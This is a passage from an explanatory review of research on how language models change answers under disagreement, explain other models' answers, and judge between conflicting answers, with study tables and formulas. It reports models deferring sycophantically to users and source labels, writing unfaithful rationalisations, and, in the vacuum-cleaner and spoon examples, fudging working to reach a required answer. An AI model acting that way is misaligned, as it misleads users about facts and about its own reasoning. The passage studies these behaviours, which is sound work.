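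The balance between the two errors varies. On a harder version of the latitude task, GPT-4o changed its answer under contrary advice 87.9% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was visible, so seeing its answer made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its answer less often when it could see it, but the researchers had no access to its confidence. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the models had to answer with one letter, which left little room for checking.

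### Experts, friends and other models

Users who paste in an answer seldom state its accuracy and at most say who produced it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured the effect of source labels by telling models what a group of friends, human experts or other language models had answered. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 at temperature 0. Each model answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of the datasets BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements).

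The groups were invented and unanimous, with one to nine members, and a random draw made each group right half the time. The four models together followed wrong groups of nine at these rates:

| | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same effect as other models. On BoolQ, the models got 10% to 12% of questions wrong without any group, so nine unanimous models added about 5 points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25.

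Whether 5 points is too little depends on how independent the nine are. Nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would shift the odds by (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, so almost any model should change its answer if they all disagreed with it. But the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Two such votes shift the odds by 5.4 to 1, which is too little to change the answer of a model that is 90% sure. Giving other models little weight is therefore defensible, although there is no evidence that these models did so for this reason. Following experts who were wrong is also not clearly a mistake, because the models were not told that the experts were right only half the time.

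In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their original answers. When they did, they moved to the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, depending on the dataset, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the person was a friend. The models gave the label "LLM" more weight than "friend" and much less than "domain expert". The prompts allowed them to answer only "YES" or "NO", without working, and included no arguments from either side.

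### The same answer with a different label

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, ran a test closer to pasting in another model's answer, because the other source was always an AI assistant. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with the excerpt needed to answer it. A model answered each question once, then reconsidered under three prompts. One prompt included no other opinion. With another, the model read that a different assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third prompt added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons.

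The experiment measured both of the rates that determine what a concession is worth. The table shows how often each model reversed its first answer:

| Model | Right answers, no label | Right answers, specialist | Wrong answers, no label | Wrong answers, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 16.9% | 21.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 23.3% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
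| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 15.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0% | 11.4% | 48.8% | 65.6% |

With no label, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so its giving in was slight evidence that the other assistant was wrong. Mistral-7B gave up wrong answers six times as often as right ones.

Disagreement from a specialist lowered every model's accuracy, by between 1.9 points for Mistral-7B and 16.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, reverses right answers at rate $h$ and reverses wrong ones at rate $b$, its accuracy changes by

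$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

which is positive only if $b/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 90% must reverse its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones just to gain anything.

That threshold is high because the other assistant always disagreed, so it was right only when the model was wrong, on roughly one question in eight. Real models disagree less often, and when they do, the other model is right much more often. In the 100-question example, A was right on 12 of the disagreements and B on 7, so B would gain from reconsidering if it gave up its wrong answers at more than 7/12 (58%) of the rate at which it gave up its right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4's unlabelled rates, that ratio is 73%, so even it would gain, although by less than half a question. Reversal rates may differ on questions where real models disagree, but the losses Tang and Lin measured don't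 show that consulting another model lowers accuracy in ordinary use.

Labelling the other assistant a specialist had mixed effects. Compared with no label, it made GPT-4o-mini reverse its answer 6.9 points more often and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 2.6 points more often, with no clear change in accuracy, so nearly all of its accuracy loss came from the disagreement itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often with the label, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

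These prompts also differed slightly in the filler sentences used to equalise their lengths. A cleaner test removed the filler and gave both sources the same two-sentence argument, so that only the description of the source differed. The specialist label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the pooled increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.3. Each of these four was 1.2 to 1.6 points less accurate with the label, but every interval included zero.

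The wording of a label also affected how often models reversed. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%. Saying that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly raised Grok 4.5's reversal rate from 8.0% to 12.0%.

An argument probably matters more than any of these labels. When the researchers added an argument to the specialist's answer in the prompts with filler, reversals rose by 13 to 36 points across five models. The amount of filler also changed, so the size of the argument's effect is uncertain.

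### Deference to the user or use of evidence?

Sensitivity to reliability is hard to explain if models give way only to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat claims in a prompt as evidence and that sycophancy occurs when they give the user's claim more weight than it deserves. (Itai Shapira also co-wrote *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.)

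The study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. It added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied the source of the endorsement, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

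Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. Models followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher accuracy for it. When the user endorsed one wrong option and a credible source endorsed another, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's. If models were mainly trying to please the user, the user's belief should have had the strongest effect.

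In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would read the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said that only correctness counted. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. To check that the models had understood who would see the answer, the researchers also gave them a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would see the reply.

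The audience test reveals less about why models behave this way than it seems to, because a model rewarded for agreeing during training could keep agreeing even when there is nobody to please. The evidence account and the training account could both be true, since the first describes how a model responds to a prompt and the second describes how it came to respond that way.

Some of the concessions to false claims were also reasonable. On a question with ten options, if a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, its answer is 81-to-1 evidence for that option over any other. A model should keep a different answer only if it was very sure of it. Following an unsupported belief is harder to defend. Models did so more often when the belief was the user's than when the same claim came from a friend or stranger, and that difference is deference unless users are better informed.

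If giving way to users is partly a use of evidence, reducing it may also make models ignore useful evidence. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Across these and the original questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. So some of Opus 5's resistance to users is resistance to suggestions from any source, which may also be why it hardly moved on Huang and Zhang's moral stories. Instructions not to defer to the user made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or a credible source.

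The researchers also looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. When they repeated the original search with different examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so sycophancy and accepting credible corrections depend only partly on the same weights.

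### Measuring the user's share

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of attributing it to the user. They asked six models for probabilities in three tasks with no certain answer: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether an action was acceptable in a particular country. Each model first estimated the probability of an outcome given some evidence, with no opinion in the prompt. Then the prompt said that a named person, such as "James", believed the outcome would occur. Finally, the prompt presented the same belief as the user's, using "I believe".

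The researchers measured sycophancy as the shift in log-odds when only the holder of the belief changes, from the named person to the user. A shift of 0.32 takes a probability from 50% to 58%, and a shift of 1.16 takes it from 50% to 76%.

| Model | Shift when a named person holds the belief | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
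| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift towards the user's opinion would have happened whoever held that opinion. The two small Llama models ignored the named person's opinion and shifted only towards the user's. An ordinary sycophancy test, which compares answers given with no opinion to answers given with the user's opinion, would not have distinguished these behaviours. The split isn't perfect, since mentioning only James's view may hint that the user shares it.

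Atwell and colleagues also checked the models' probabilities against Bayes' rule, using only figures that each model had supplied. From a model's probability for outcome $X$ before it sees evidence $E$, and its probabilities for that evidence if $X$ is true or false, the rule gives

$$P^{*}(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

For example, suppose a model assigns $X$ a 60% probability, and assigns the evidence a 50% probability if $X$ is true and 25% if $X$ is false. After seeing the evidence, it should assign $X$ a 75% probability. If it assigns 90%, it has overreacted by 15 points. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

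Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models typically missed their own Bayesian figures by 20 to 45 points. The user's agreement generally made the error worse when a model had overreacted to the evidence. When a model had underreacted, agreement usually moved it closer to the right figure, but for a bad reason, much as Gemma's two errors cancelled out. This measure is stricter than the comparison with a named person because it gives the user's opinion no value as evidence.

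The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probabilities. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for a named person rose from about zero to 0.66. So training could reduce deference to the user without making the model less responsive to other people, at least in one very small model. However, models have more need to accept other kinds of evidence than a stranger's bare opinion.

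### Explaining a concession to another model

Shapira and colleagues did not test another AI model as a source. The closest source they tested was a neutral third party ("I asked someone else, and they said the answer was..."), which influenced models less than the user's own belief did. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, groups of other models had about as much influence as groups of friends. If the evidence account is right, a bare answer from an unnamed model should therefore have little effect.

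Recent models seem to fit that prediction. On 250 questions, Tang and Lin compared simply asking a model to reconsider with telling it that another assistant had given the opposite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up 3.6% of its right answers when asked to reconsider and 5.8% when told of the disagreement. For Grok 4.5, the rates were 0.9% and 4.0%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the two rates differed by half a percentage point or less. Claude Sonnet 4 fits less well, because in the main experiment an unlabelled assistant's bare answer raised the share of right answers it gave up from 5.7% to 22.0%.

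Most pasted answers include reasons, so the evidence account predicts that a model will give way more often to good arguments than to bad ones. When the specialist gave a two-sentence argument, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to right answers 57.7% of the time and to wrong ones 24.7% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 66.7% and 28.1%. At those rates, a model's switch to the other answer would multiply the odds that the answer is right by about 2.3. However, the figures for right answers rest on only 26 and 21 questions. The models could also check each argument against an excerpt that contained the answer, which someone pasting one chatbot's reply into another often can't supply.

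None of these experiments varied only the user's apparent opinion of another model's answer, so it is unknown how much that opinion contributes when a model concedes.

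## Can a model explain why another model gave its answer?

A user who pastes A's answer into a conversation with B often wants B to explain why A gave that answer, as well as judge it. B can write a fluent explanation whether or not it knows the reason, so the user needs to know what kind of explanation it is.

### Argument, route and cause

In one word problem, each bracelet takes 12 large beads and twice as many small ones, and Caitlin has 528 beads, half of them large and half small. How many bracelets can she make? The answer is 11, because each bracelet uses 24 small beads and she has only 264. Suppose A answers 22 and the user asks B why.

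B might look for a valid argument, one that leads from the facts of the problem to the answer without a mistake. No valid argument leads to 22, because 22 is wrong. When A's answer is right, B can often find a valid argument by solving the problem itself, which it can do without knowing anything about A.

B might instead suggest steps that could have led someone to 22. For example, dividing the 264 large beads by 12 gives 22, so A may not have accounted for the small beads running out first.

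An explanation is faithful only if it identifies the actual cause, which is whatever, including chance, made A write "22" and not something else. Even a valid argument can be unfaithful, since A may have reached a correct answer by remembering a similar problem or by making two mistakes that cancelled out.

### What the pasted text leaves out

B has only the text of A's reply, and different causes can produce the same text. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) list five ways to get 22 in the bracelet problem in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*. One is to treat the large beads as the limit, another is to work out both limits and pick the higher, and a third is to divide all 528 beads by 24. If A's whole reply is "22", B can't tell which of these A used, if any.

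A model has more to go on when explaining another model's answer if it can read that model's reasoning, but the reasoning can leave out the cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked the small model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given the original prompt, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. It chose the show in all 30 replies when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. A second model that read the reasoning would have had good grounds for naming popularity, but would have missed the main cause, which was the show's position in the list.

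The researchers found that cause by experimenting on the model. In their method, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in ways that might remove it, and collects a new batch of replies to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the mistake.

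Someone who had only read Gemma's reply could not have ruled out other explanations that sounded just as reasonable, such as confusion from the surrounding code or the lack of a comment explaining what the two parameters did. But the error was as common when the function appeared alone, and the model still made it about 73% of the time when the comment was included.

### Reasoning towards a known conclusion

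B is also given the answer before it writes the explanation, and this can distort the reasoning it writes. Ikram and colleagues saw this when they simulated pupils' mistakes to test tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mathematics problem, the correct answer and a pupil's wrong answer, and asked it to write the pupil's working with a single believable mistake that led to the wrong answer. They told the model not to backtrack and allowed it to declare an answer unreachable.

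In one problem, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at a green house, two more at a red house and half of the rest at an orange house, which leaves her with 5. She started with 18, but the model had to reach 36. It worked backwards from 5 to 10 and then to 12, correctly treated 12 as two-thirds of the original number, and got 18. Then it wrote that this wasn't right and that she started with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. That is the same correct calculation, and its result is 18, not 36.

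The model had missed a plausible way to reach 36. A pupil who mistook the 12 remaining vacuum cleaners for a third of the original number, instead of two-thirds, would have calculated 12 × 3 = 36.

The researchers call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". In another example, the model correctly worked out that a package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach the required answer of 4.

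A second model, gpt-oss-120b, rated how realistic each of 26,584 such explanations was. It gave 67.3% of them the highest score and 23.8% the lowest, which the researchers reserved for explanations with an unmotivated final step or incoherent reasoning. They don't report how many showed each fault. The rating model also missed some of these faults. One of the five accepted explanations for the answer of 22 bracelets reaches the correct answer, 11, and then doubles it for no reason.

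In a stricter check, the researchers removed the final answer from each explanation and had a small model, trained to continue flawed working without correcting it, finish the calculation. It reached the intended wrong answer in only 42.9% of cases. The small model itself caused some of these failures, because it recovered the recorded answer from only 70.2% of the pupils' solutions in the original test data. Even so, many of the explanations that looked realistic probably lacked a step that led to the answer.

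A model that knows how to solve a problem can have trouble following someone else's mistake. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to continue a pupil's flawed working without correcting anything, and it gave the correct answer 70.4% of the time and the pupil's answer 21.6% of the time. A strong adjudicator might therefore switch from A's reasoning to its own. The study did not test this directly, because the models were imitating pupils, not explaining another model's answer. A newer model that reasons at length might also search for a believable mistake before it starts writing.

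### Persuasive arguments for either side

A rationalisation can be persuasive even if it adds no facts. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of everyday knowledge, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. They had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against both the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People and 17 models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

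One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that people in many households share a bedroom. That may be true, but nothing in the question suggests that this person does.

The average ratings were as follows.

| Test and raters | Right answer, no argument | Wrong answer, no argument | Right answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument for |
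|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, people | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Social IQA, OpenAI models | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Social IQA, other models | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, people | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenAI models | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, other models | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

When the right answer came with an argument against it and the wrong answer came with an argument for it, the models on average rated the wrong answer higher on both tests. People did so only on Social IQA, and by a small margin. The raters judged each answer separately, so these ratings don't show which answer they would have picked if they had seen both together. But if B explains why A's answer makes sense and why B's own did not, its reply contains both kinds of argument.

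Showing raters arguments both for and against an answer reduced the effect but didn't remove it. People's ratings of right answers still fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points, while ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. An argument for a right answer also lowered people's ratings, by 0.26 points on one test and 0.44 on the other, but it raised the models' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when they see an argument for it. The study's models, which range from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and Llama 3.3, are now old.

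### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers usually can't observe the cause of an answer directly, but they can test the predictions that follow from an explanation. Suppose B's explanation is that A reached 22 by counting only the large beads. If that is right, A should still answer 22 when Caitlin has 240 more small beads. If A instead divided all the beads by 24, its answer should change to 32. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will answer when the question changes, a property called simulatability.

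In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model read a description of a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The researchers then took a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two details. An observer, also a language model, predicted the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

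They summarise the benefit as the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an observer is right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

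All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5% when averaged over five observers. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Random variation in the answers limits the possible gain. An observer given Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

For the models whose figures the paper lists, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

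The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The gains were then slightly lower:

| Models whose answers the observers predicted | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
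| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The differences range from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none is likely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the advantage is small. If observers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, a 4.3-point difference in the gain would mean only 1.3 more correct predictions in 100. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own.

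This result gives only limited support for using one model to adjudicate another's answers, because the experiment covered only cases where both models gave the same answer. The second model was explaining its own reasons, which may have resembled the first model's. When the models disagree, the second has no reasons of its own for the first model's answer.

### When explanations do not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of test on harder material and found that explanations did not consistently help. Their observers read a conversation containing an odd or mistaken reply and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of five observers predicted better when they also saw an explanation from the model that wrote the reply, either Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. After the researchers trained the two Qwen models on the findings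 of earlier investigations, the models' explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

Several differences between the studies could account for the conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the earlier study used yes-or-no decisions about structured records, whereas theirs used unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations. Their observers also saw the whole reply, which may already have contained most of what an explanation could add, while observers without the explanation in the earlier study saw only the question and the answer. The explaining models also differed, since both Qwen models ran with reasoning off. The conditions that produced no gain look more like those in which a user pastes in A's answer, because A's reply usually includes some reasons and the user asks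 about it because it seems odd.

The main experiment gave observers three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none improved their predictions either. The researchers examined one tool's output for 479 edits that did change the behaviour. The output explicitly linked the edited feature to the behaviour in only 3 cases.

Even without any tool or explanation, Claude Opus 4.8 was right about roughly 74% of the proposed edits after reading Gemma's conversations, where guessing would have given about 50%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. So an adjudicator can be much better than chance at guessing from the text alone what influenced another model. However, the researchers had selected behaviour with a clear cause, and a typical disagreement between chatbots may not have one.

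### Asking why and asking what would change

The wording of the question also affects how well a model identifies the cause. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues planted a cue in the prompt. Some prompts described a personal dispute and included the user's opinion about who was at fault. Others were multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers repeatedly sampled replies with and without the cue to determine whether it had changed the answer. It had in half of the cases.

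Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation. In one version, it had to explain why the other model had given its answer, and a judge model checked whether the explanation attributed the answer to the cue. In the other version, it had to predict whether removing the cue would change the answer. Its accuracy, calculated from the paper's error rates, was approximately as follows.

| Model that gave the answer | Cue | Asked why | Asked whether removing the cue would change the answer |
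|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint | 78% | 80% |

When asked why another model gave its answer, Opus attributed it to the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference. An adjudicator's claim that another model was just agreeing with its user may therefore be worthless as evidence, even when it is true. When asked for a prediction instead, Opus was much better at distinguishing cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't.

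The Qwen models were worse than Opus at explaining their own answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the hint only 9% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B did so 38% of the time, while Opus did so about 90% of the time for both models. An outside model can thus identify an influence that a model's own explanation omits. But Opus also attributed the answer to the hint in 36% to 43% of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

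These results make it doubtful that a model is always the best source on its own behaviour. To test this further, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, and Mayne and colleagues tested much larger ones, so it is still unsettled whether models have useful private knowledge of their reasons.

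### Explaining a change of mind

After B concedes, a user may ask it why it changed its answer. B will generate its reply with the concession already in the conversation, so the reply could be a rationalisation too.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same factual question. The study gave documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training to eight models, counting versions with reasoning on and off separately. In one condition, the user presented a source with a different answer after the model had answered. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

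In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one condition and rejected it in the other. The study removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice had to name the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Both times, it wrote that he was an amateur astronomer, that he had co-discovered a famous comet in 1965 and that he taught the guitar. It then accepted "politician" in one answer and rejected it in the other. Facts that appear in the reasoning for both answers can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

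The similarity score may exaggerate the point, because two texts about the same person will share most of their content even when their conclusions differ. In the reply that accepted "politician", Claude added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was one. That sentence could be the real reason for the answer, but it would barely affect the score. GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer: it cited specific facts in one condition and said it lacked knowledge in the other. This finding rests on only 12 pairs.

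The models in that study wrote their reasoning before their answers, so the study doesn't show how they would explain a change afterwards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) comes closer. Six models read three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote the formal, hesitant answer, and the 45-year-old wrote the jokey one about ice hockey tickets. After each attempt, the researcher told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain what had led to its choices.

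DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. Without information about where the answers came from, it matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, though its average stated confidence was 88%. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate, at 25%, but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. How often a model's explanations mention stereotyping seems to depend more on its style of explanation than on its accuracy.

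Lee interprets such explanations as plausible text, not as a record of how the model reached its judgement. The data don't fully establish this, because a model can be bad at a task and still right about the reason. DeepSeek's errors do look like stereotyping, since it usually gave the formal answer to one of the two adults. A test of whether the explanations were faithful would change the style of the texts and check whether the models' choices changed with it. The study also covers only three texts, and counting keywords can't show whether a model was blaming itself.

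If B's explanation for changing its answer is that it overlooked a detail, the detail may be real and important, and the user can check whether it is in the question. It is much harder to establish whether B had overlooked it.

### Guesses that a user can check

A model's explanation of another model's answer can still suggest useful hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible explanations of each. Other researchers had already identified the causes, but the descriptions left them out. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a question in English because someone had translated the questions in its training data into English but left the replies in Russian. For every behaviour, the known cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four examples are too few to give a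 success rate, but they suggest that a model may be better at listing possible causes than at identifying the right one.

The easiest hypothesis to check is often that a model misread the question. Suppose a user asks when England last won a major football trophy, and A answers 1966 while B answers 2025. B may suggest that A interpreted the question as being only about the men's team. The user can check by asking A about each team separately. If A answers 1966 for the men and 2025 for the women, the models agree about the facts and only interpreted the original question differently.

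Testing other guesses requires changing the question and asking it several times in fresh conversations. Gemma misread the random-number function in 87% of its replies and was correct in the other 13%, so one correct reply after a change of names would have been weak evidence. Three correct replies in a row would have happened by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Sometimes the user doesn't need to know what caused A's answer. If A's reply to the bracelet problem includes the line "264 ÷ 12 = 22 bracelets", B can point out that 22 bracelets need 528 small beads and that Caitlin has only 264. The objection holds even if A wrote that line after arriving at 22 in some other way.

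## Can a model pick the correct one of two conflicting answers?

Anyone can check B's objection to 22 bracelets with one multiplication. Users often have no such check, so they ask B which of two answers is right. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. They have studied judges far more than explanations, because developers use judges to grade other models' answers in bulk.

The best recent models do well at picking the correct answer when one of the two is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, partly on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and the older GPT-4o 66.7%. The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that offer it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1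 Pro, so these models may do better in ordinary use. On the other hand, JudgeBench dates from 2025, and its problems may have been in the training data of newer models, which could have raised their scores.

These differences are harder to see on tests based on people's preferences. On MT-Bench, whose labels record which reply human experts preferred, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 there, but scored 66.4% on JudgeBench.

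### One answer, two answers or a panel

A judge can grade one answer, compare two, or vote in a panel. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt tells the judge to be impartial, ignore order and length, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then choose A, B or a tie. Accuracy is only one of the six factors, so a judge that follows these instructions could choose a wrong answer because it is more detailed. The judge also has no way to report that both answers are wrong.

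*GPBam* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different developers to mark German law essays. Each model receives the case, a reference solution and the essay. The researchers also submit controls, such as the solution to a different case, to check that the models give low marks where they should. *GPBam* cites earlier research on German exam scripts in which the pooled marks of three models agreed with expert marks more closely than those of the best of the three alone.

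Shared errors affect panels as well as majority votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a cheaper, specialised judge with three language models. On 92 health verdicts that the specialised judge got wrong, the language models repeated its error 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

### In conversation and side by side

When B judges between its own answer and A's, the user can paste A's answer into the existing conversation or show both answers together in a new one. *Challenging the Evaluator* compared the two methods. Eight models each answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), LogiQA (logic), MedMCQA (medicine), MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro. The researchers then paired each model's answers with conflicting ones from the other models, which gave 66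 to 119 pairs per dataset, depending on the model. They chose the pairs so that the model's own answer was right in about half of them and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

In the conversation version, the model saw the other answer with its full reasoning as a follow-up message and had to give a final choice. In the side-by-side version, it saw the question and both answers in a single prompt that asked which was correct. The models switched to the other answer at these rates, in per cent:

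| Model | Own answer right, conversation | Own answer right, side by side | Own answer wrong, conversation | Own answer wrong, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
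| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
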